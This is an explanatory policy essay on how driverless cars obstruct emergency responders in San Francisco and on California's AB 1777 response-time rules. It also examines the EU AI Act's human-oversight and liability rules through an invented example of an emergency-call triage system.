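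*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes, on behalf of the city's emergency services, what firefighters do when a driverless car makes a mistake at an emergency scene. They first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's staff cannot move the car remotely, they may release it to a firefighter, who drives it away. Each of these steps takes someone away from the emergency.

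San Francisco's fire department had complained about driverless cars for years. In August 2023 it told state regulators that the cars were increasingly interfering with its work, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). According to the same slides, a car that blocks firefighters should respond to their directions "immediately".

### What the company's control room does

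Waymo's "fleet response" staff answer questions from the driving software, according to iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' regulation *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal while the software keeps driving, whereas a remote driver steers and brakes in real time.

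For most of a journey, the car drives without asking a person to confirm its decisions. At a traffic light that has lost power, it should treat the junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes it first asks a person to confirm its plan. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars. During a check, the car is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts only if a person approves. If nobody replies, the car waits in the road.

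### The night the traffic lights failed

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed. The company suspended its service at 5.55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, about two per car. San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses the number of stops with the number of cars. After 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on. Staff or responders had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo first claimed that the data were confidential but later released these totals. It cautioned that a car that received remote help during a stop may not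 have needed it.

The fire department's dispatch records identify three emergencies that Waymo cars disrupted:

| Emergency | What the car did |
|---|---|
| Substation fire, 2.18 pm | Blocked traffic, so the first crew had to move it to let other units in |
| Ambulance call, 5.14 pm | Stopped the ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late |
| Fire near Grant Avenue, 5.32 pm | Blocked the street and a second fire unit |

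The city sent the robotaxi companies messages at 5.32 and 5.37 to avoid the area around Grant Avenue. A dispatcher rang Waymo's hotline for responders at 5.43 about the car blocking the street, and was still on hold at 5.53.

Dispatchers called that hotline 31 times during the afternoon and evening, for a total of 2 hours 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the 911 centre was handling 43 per cent more calls than on an average day. In the end the mayor contacted Waymo directly. He had also needed to text the company in June 2025, after dispatchers spent 38 minutes on the hotline without getting an effective response.

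The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. Its records probably understate the trouble the cars caused, because crews had more urgent things to do than write reports. The city acknowledges that the records also cannot fully separate that trouble from the effects of the power cut.

### Why one power cut stops hundreds of cars

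Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025), a blog post on the outage, describes the backlog as saturation, in which demand uses up all of a system's capacity. As an invented example, suppose 20 remote assistants serve 800 cars and take 30 seconds to answer each question, so they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one question every 40 minutes, for a total of 20 a minute, or half the staff's capacity.

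Then the lights go out, and each car needs help after every five minutes of driving. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the others ask only 40 questions a minute:

cars still driving = 40 × 5 = 200

cars waiting = 800 − 200 = 600

average wait = 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes

Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave 400 cars waiting five minutes each. The company would need 80 assistants to keep up. If the cars requested help only once every 25 minutes, the original 20 could manage. As with drone pilots, an average day is a poor guide to how many staff are needed.

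Waymo chose to reduce how often its cars request a human check. It began giving them information about power cuts so that they would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This is probably the right remedy, but it means that nobody checks the car's plan when the plan is wrong.

Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some waiting robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have been unable to request help.

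Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the responders' hotline. The company had since adjusted its driving software, given hotline staff more training and begun to rank problems by urgency. It would not disclose how many cars it has for each remote worker, the figure a city would need to judge whether the queue could form again.

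### What California now requires

California passed Assembly Bill 1777 (AB 1777) in 2024, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024) gives the text of the law's main section, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies it to companies that carry the public.

| What the company must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Answer its emergency phone line for responders | 30 seconds |
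| Connect a responder who uses the car's voice link to a person | 30 seconds |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area after an emergency message | 2 minutes |
| Stop a car, move it as a responder directs, or let the responder move it | No limit |
| Get its cars out of the area | No limit |
| Give officials what they need to start sending such messages | 30 business days |

The phone line must be free to public agencies and open whenever the cars are on the road. A person who knows the car's situation must answer it. If a car has a manual override, the company must let police and firefighters use it and train them to do so. Heavy goods vehicles are exempt from the sections of the law on the voice link and the override.

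The two-minute rule requires a company only to "issue direction to its fleet" within that time, so the company can meet the deadline while its cars are still in the emergency zone. If they stay there, the California DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) described the rule more strictly, announcing that any car already inside the zone must exit and no others may enter. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department reworded its draft definition after commenters objected that it went further than the law.

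The rules also set no minimum number of remote staff, but a company has to describe how it decides how many it needs. They limit how long a company can take to answer responders' calls but not requests from its cars, even though those requests started December's backlog.

A driverless car has no driver for police to ticket. Since 1 July, an officer who sees a violation can instead issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the company. At a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the company to send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous.

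The notice carries no fine. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, argues in ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that the follow-up to the notice is what matters. After a notice, the DMV can demand video and sensor data and restrict the fleet.

Companies must also report "vehicle immobilizations" every quarter, but the definition covers only cars that somebody had to retrieve or drive away, so most of December's 1,593 stops would not count. A car could block a fire engine for ten minutes, then drive off by itself, and not appear in the report.

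### One order, from the fire commander to an empty street

Suppose a restaurant is on fire and the commander wants two blocks clear of robotaxis for two hours. In the example below, the company takes as long as the law allows, and all other times are invented.

| Minutes | Step | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The commander radios the dispatcher | |
| 1:00 | The dispatcher sends the company the location and duration | None |
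| 3:00 | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the blocks | 2 minutes |
| 4:00 | Two cars have left, but a third is stuck behind a hose, and a firefighter presses its voice link | None |
| 4:30 | A remote worker answers | 30 seconds |
| 5:30 | The worker finds no safe path and releases the car | None |
| 6:30 | The firefighter has driven it round the corner | None |

The law limits only two and a half of these six and a half minutes. If several companies run cars in the city, the dispatcher has to reach each one, and the two-minute limit applies to each company separately.

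The limits would still have helped at Grant Avenue. The city sent its first message in the same minute it dispatched the crew, so Waymo would have had to direct its cars away by 5.34, two minutes before the first fire engine arrived. Somebody would have had to answer the 5.43 call within 30 seconds. It is unclear whether a company could keep to those times with hundreds of cars needing help, and San Francisco wants regulators to make companies test their emergency plans with the city.

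A firefighter can sometimes skip the call. Each company must publish a plan that tells responders how to move a car out of the road, with the remote staff or on their own. If a car has an override that works without the company's permission, one step could replace the last three.

### Fireworks, traffic cones and a rolling roadblock

Three days after the new rules took effect, San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks ended in a huge traffic jam. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* puts the number at around a dozen. Some ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove them. At one junction, a line of robotaxis sat behind a disabled one instead of driving round it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving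 Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers behind them slowly realised the cars weren't moving and overtook them. Waymo blamed extreme congestion.

An order to leave the area cannot free a car that is already boxed in, so officials would have had to give the order before the fireworks began. But AB 1777 ties such orders to an emergency, which it defines as sudden and unexpected, and a 4 July fireworks display is neither. Cities need a similar power to order cars away from planned events.

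Waymo's problems on freeways were more dangerous. The company began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides, recalled 3,871 cars for a software fix and returned to freeways in July. According to its recall notice, the cars might fail to recognise a construction zone, or enter one because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

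In November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while debris was cleared, and officers had to block it with their cars. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Under the DMV's rules, this means a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running while it investigates.

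The Interstate 280 case shows a limit of AB 1777. An officer using a patrol car to hold back freeway traffic gives the order by driving a certain way, and cannot walk up to a moving robotaxi to use its voice link. A phone call might work, but the robotaxi could pass the roadblock before anyone at the company understood the problem. Driverless cars need to obey the same signals as human drivers, and the phone line should be for cases where they don't.

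Waymo has since suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. The order has no end date, and Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can be lifted. The DMV has reason to ask for strong evidence, because the May fix did not prevent the November incidents.

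### Fewer injuries on the road

None of this means that Waymo's cars are more dangerous overall than human drivers. In late 2025 the company said its cars had 91 per cent fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. That comparison is Waymo's own, but an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per mile is falling, although its number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars.

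Crash statistics do not include a patient who waits 40 extra minutes for an ambulance. They also average over millions of ordinary miles, while obstruction is concentrated in the few hours when a city most needs its streets clear. San Francisco is planning for a major earthquake, in which stalled cars could block evacuation routes. However, human drivers also block fire engines, and San Francisco's filing gives no comparable rate for them. Banning robotaxis because they obstruct responders could mean more people hurt in crashes, so clearing them from emergencies faster is a better answer.

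### False orders and wrong ones

AB 1777 lets a wide group of people command driverless cars. Emergency response officials, who include but are not limited to dispatchers, police officers and first responders, can send a message to clear an area by any "commonly available" method. This is convenient in a disaster, but it also gives an impostor many ways to send a false order. A company must certify that its cars meet industry standards for defending against false control commands. That may protect the cars from hackers, but not the hotline from a caller who pretends to be a fire captain.

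The two-minute limit also leaves little time to check who sent the message, so companies should check more carefully when a false order could do more harm. A false order to close one block only causes a detour, so the company can obey first and call the 911 centre afterwards. A false order to clear a whole district could send hundreds of cars into the same few streets, so somebody should confirm it before the fleet moves. A false order to stop an occupied car or unlock its controls is the most dangerous, because a criminal could use it to reach the passenger. The remote worker should look through the car's cameras and, if the caller isn't clearly a responder at an emergency, confirm the order with the dispatcher.

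Real officials can misuse the power too. Police might close an area to robotaxis because a protest is inconvenient. The law requires an emergency and a reasonable duration, but these limits have little effect unless somebody later reviews the orders. Cities should publish a log of these orders.

An honest official may also give a wrong order. AB 1777's main section does not say who is responsible for the result. Before carrying the public, a company has to prove that it can pay damages for collisions its cars cause, but this only ensures that the money is there if a court finds the company liable. A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each side could know and control. If an officer waves a robotaxi through a junction and it hits a cyclist in plain view, the company should be held responsible, because a car that has been ordered to proceed should still brake. If a commander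 sends the car down a street where she knows a wall is about to collapse, she is at fault and her department should pay the damages.

The remote worker is in the most awkward position, because she must comply with the officer's commands during a traffic stop but sees the scene only through the car's sensors. If the car then hurts someone, she could easily become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure she had little control over. The rules require the car to keep, for three years, sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. The company and the 911 centre should keep recordings of the orders for just as long, so that a court can tell whether she made a mistake or followed the officer's orders.

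Under California's rules, a firefighter who takes the wheel of a driverless car counts as its driver. If he scrapes a parked van while moving a robotaxi away from a hydrant, the city could have to pay for the damage, even though he was fixing the company's problem. Waymo and San Francisco already agree that the city's crews do too much of this work. The state could make companies pay for any damage a responder causes while moving their cars in an emergency, unless the responder was reckless.

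## European law on human oversight, applied to an emergency control room

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to design certain systems so that people can oversee them, and requires the organisations that use those systems to appoint people fit to do so. It sets no response deadlines for control rooms like the one in California, where a robotaxi company has 30 seconds to answer a firefighter.

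In this invented example, a publicly run control room in the EU takes 100,000 emergency calls a year. In spring 2028 it starts using new software that transcribes each call, ranks it from priority 1 (most urgent) to 4 and proposes an ambulance. The operator can accept or change each suggestion. One evening a woman calls about her husband, who is sweating and has a pain in his stomach. She speaks the local language badly. The software ranks the call as priority 3, and the operator accepts the ranking. The ambulance takes 50 minutes to arrive, and the man dies of a heart attack.

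### Why the software counts as high-risk

The Act allows "high-risk" systems but attaches heavy duties to them. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and its point 5(d) covers software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches first responders or decides which call they go to first. The control room's software classifies calls and decides which come first. It also proposes ambulances, which probably counts as dispatching.

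A product that only advises an operator can still be high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a human check doesn't change. One of the draft's examples of a high-risk system only alerts call-takers to life-threatening calls waiting in the queue and leaves every decision to them. Another closely resembles the Copenhagen software that checked calls for signs of cardiac arrest.

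The Act exempts some systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work. A display that shows an incident commander casualties' locations and body temperatures would qualify, provided it did not rank the casualties. A maker cannot claim the exemption just by adding a human check or by splitting one product into harmless-looking modules.

The draft is more lenient about programs that transcribe poor-quality calls and pick out keywords. It leaves them out because they do not classify the call. This is questionable, since an operator who sees "stomach" highlighted and "sweating" missing is already more likely to choose priority 3. The exclusion does not help the maker in the example, because the same product also ranks the calls.

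The European Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026, and its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July as the end of the consultation. Apparently, no final version had come out by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's note, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

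### Which other security systems the Act covers

| System | How the Act treats it |
|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Banned, with narrow exceptions that count as high-risk |
| Safety software for road traffic, digital networks, water, gas, heating or electricity | High-risk, as critical infrastructure |
| Police software that profiles people, estimates their risk of offending or judges the reliability of evidence | High-risk, as law enforcement |
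| Gunshot and gun detectors | High-risk if the maker specifically intends them to decide when or where responders go |
| Software that closes burglar alarms at a private centre | Probably not high-risk |
| Driverless cars and drones | Mostly left to vehicle and aviation law |
| Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Outside the Act |

The entry for critical infrastructure covers only "safety components". A program that shuts down an overheating turbine would qualify, but one that watches a power station's fence for thieves might not. Annex III's entry on student misbehaviour concerns cheating in tests, so a European school could not rely on it for protection against an alert like Kenwood's.

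The private alarm centre is the most doubtful omission, because its software can decide that nobody calls the police. But the centre only asks for police, who decide whether to go, and private guards are probably not an emergency service under the Act.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

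Software already on the market by then is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. A maker that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged model afterwards without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so a public control room could use an older product without these protections for up to two years and eight months. A private ambulance company's control room might do so for much longer, if the law doesn't treat it as a public authority.

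Makers and users must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but under the Omnibus they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a sufficient level.

A maker that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. Germany's standards body, DIN, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), has issued a practical guide for use in the meantime.

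### What the maker has to build

Before selling the software, the maker must manage its risks, check its training data, document it, and make it accurate, robust and secure. The maker certifies all this itself, because among Annex III systems only biometric ones may need an outside assessor. The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do.

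The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to notice when it goes wrong. In the example, the maker should tell the control room how much less accurately the software ranks calls from people who speak the language badly. The operator that evening probably would not have been helped by a figure in a manual, but might have been helped by a warning beside the priority that the software could not interpret most of the call.

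The Act also names automation bias and requires makers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, since the Swedish dispatchers who could see when their software's confidence was low still followed it about as often as when its confidence was high. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on makers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias.

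Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. "Priority 3" could mean that the patient is probably stable, or only that the software found no sign of danger in the words it recognised. The difference matters most for callers like the woman in the example.

Operators must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. A button for this is easy to provide, but operators will accept the system's priority more often if accepting takes one click and changing it means typing a reason while the next call rings. Reversing a decision is harder still once the ambulance is on its way to someone else.

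Finally, the people overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a "safe state". A factory robot is usually safe once it stops, but emergency calls still need ranking after the system halts. A safe state here means that operators rank the calls based on their own questions to callers, so the control room needs enough staff who still know how to do this.

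All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 does not specify how long an operator must have to decide. DIN's draft has clauses on reaction time, overload, cases where nobody could intervene in time, and testing for automation bias. The testing clause would be a real improvement on awareness alone if the final standard requires makers to measure how often people catch the machine's mistakes.

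### What the control room has to do

The duties of the organisation that uses the software are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The control room must:

- appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- follow the maker's instructions and monitor how the system performs
- stop using it, and tell the maker or distributor and the regulator, if there is reason to think it presents a risk
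- report a serious incident immediately, to the maker first
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell its staff before they start working with the system, and tell the people whom its decisions concern

"Authority" and "support" are the most useful words in the list. An operator who needs a supervisor's permission to raise a priority lacks authority, and one with six calls waiting arguably lacks support. The duty to tell people is awkward in an emergency because nobody should read a legal notice to a woman whose husband has collapsed, so the control room would have to publicise the software in advance.

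Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe the human oversight in the assessment and send the results to the regulator. A public control room also may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database of high-risk AI.

### Green's objection

A control room could do all of this and still have operators who seldom catch the software's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. It compares what the policies require of people with research on how people work with algorithms, and concludes that the vast majority of this research suggests people cannot reliably meet those requirements.

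He therefore also concludes that if a rule lets a government use a doubtful algorithm as long as a person watches it, and that person can't correct it, the rule makes the algorithm look safe without making it safer. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to be watching. In the example, the control room could point out that its operator had training, a warning about automation bias and a button marked "change priority", but she did not press the button.

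Green proposes two stages of "institutional oversight", rather than a ban on algorithms or an end to human judgement in government. First, a government agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Then it would publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process.

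The best reply is that, under the AI Act, human oversight is not a substitute for a sound product. Software stays on the high-risk list even when a person is added, and its maker must still meet the requirements on accuracy, data and risk. The EU's data protection law differs because it restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a person can take a decision outside the restriction. The AI Act's Article 27 assessment also resembles part of Green's first stage. Emergency call-taking also suits human oversight fairly well, because an operator who doubts the ranking can question the caller.

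The reply is only a partial answer. Articles 14, 26 and 27 do not require anyone to show that the operators in a particular control room catch errors, and no elected body has to approve the purchase. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that standards for testing compliance are still in development. A regulator with a checklist could confirm that the button exists, that the training took place and that the manual mentions automation bias, but learn very little about how oversight works during an actual shift.

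A control room could find out for itself. Suppose the software ranks 200 of its 100,000 calls a year too low. Before the launch, the managers play operators 300 old recordings whose outcomes are known. In 40 of them the priority on the screen is deliberately too low, and the operators correct 16, or 40 per cent. If they did as well on real calls:

corrected = 200 × 0.4 = 80

still ranked too low = 200 − 80 = 120

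A test this small is imprecise, and the true share of corrections could be anywhere from about a quarter to a little over half. But managers could still learn from it that operators are an unreliable safeguard, which they could not learn from a training certificate.

The same example raises a problem for Green's alternative. Suppose the operators, working without the software, had ranked 150 calls a year too low. They then do better with the software than without it, even though they miss most of its mistakes. Green's rule requires evidence that the oversight is effective as well as evidence that decisions improve, so it could block a product that spares 30 patients a dangerous wait.

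It would be better to judge the software by how well it and the operator perform together than to rely on the operator to catch its mistakes. Green is right that the evidence should come before the purchase and that the public should see it. A regional council could approve the software's use once and set a limit on missed emergencies, above which the control room must switch the software off. A vote on every update would be too slow because the software changes every few weeks.

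### Who would pay for the fatal ranking

The AI Act does not give the widow compensation. Regulators can fine companies that break it, but the fines do not go to her. She would have to rely on liability law, which treats the maker, the control room and the operator very differently.

Her claim against the maker would come under the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. The widow has to prove that the software was defective, that her husband died, and that the defect caused his death, but she doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

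A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong ranking does not prove a defect, because any ranking system makes mistakes, as people do. A pattern would be much stronger evidence, for instance if the software ranked heart attacks too low three times as often for callers who speak the language poorly as for fluent callers, and the maker had not tested for it.

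The Directive makes it easier for her to prove a defect. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the maker broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, and such rules could include the AI Act's requirements. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect was likely. The maker can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

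Her claim may still fail on causation. A faster ambulance saves many but not all people with heart attacks, so a court would want medical evidence that this man would probably have lived.

The maker would surely point out that the operator could have changed the priority. This does not reduce what it owes the widow, because under the Directive a maker stays fully liable even if somebody else's mistake contributed to the harm. A contract clause making "the trained user" responsible for every decision does not remove that liability either. The maker can try to recover part of the money from the control room afterwards. These rules largely answer Green's worry about blame, at least for compensation. The American students suing over the Kenwood alert, by contrast, have accused the vendor of negligence.

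The control room would normally be liable only if it was at fault, under rules that differ between countries. Putting untrained staff in charge of oversight, or ignoring earlier reports of bad rankings, would be good evidence of fault. If the managers had raised the threshold for priority 1 to conserve ambulances, they should bear the main responsibility. If they altered the software substantially without the maker's involvement, the control room could count as a manufacturer under the Directive. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove against users of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

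The AI Act places duties on organisations, not on the individual control room operator. Her employer would usually pay for any damage her mistakes caused. In Germany, for example, a public body is liable for its officials' conduct and can recover the money from them only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. She could still face discipline or, in a serious case, prosecution.

Whether the operator deserves blame depends on what she heard. If the caller said that her husband had collapsed and was turning grey, and the operator left the call at priority 3, she made a serious mistake of her own. If she heard only "stomach pain" through a poor translation, she had little more information than the software did. If the software ranked the call while it was in the queue and the man died before anyone answered, the operator had no decision to make.

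The logs could settle much of this, but they may no longer exist. The widow generally has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known of the harm, the defect and who was responsible. Article 26 lets the control room delete its logs after six months, unless the system's purpose or another law calls for longer. The Directive's rule on disclosure would not help her if she sued only the maker and the logs were on the control room's servers. Claims under the Directive usually expire ten years after the product was sold, so whenever a patient dies after a low ranking, the control room should keep the recording, the ranking and the operator's changes for at least ten years.
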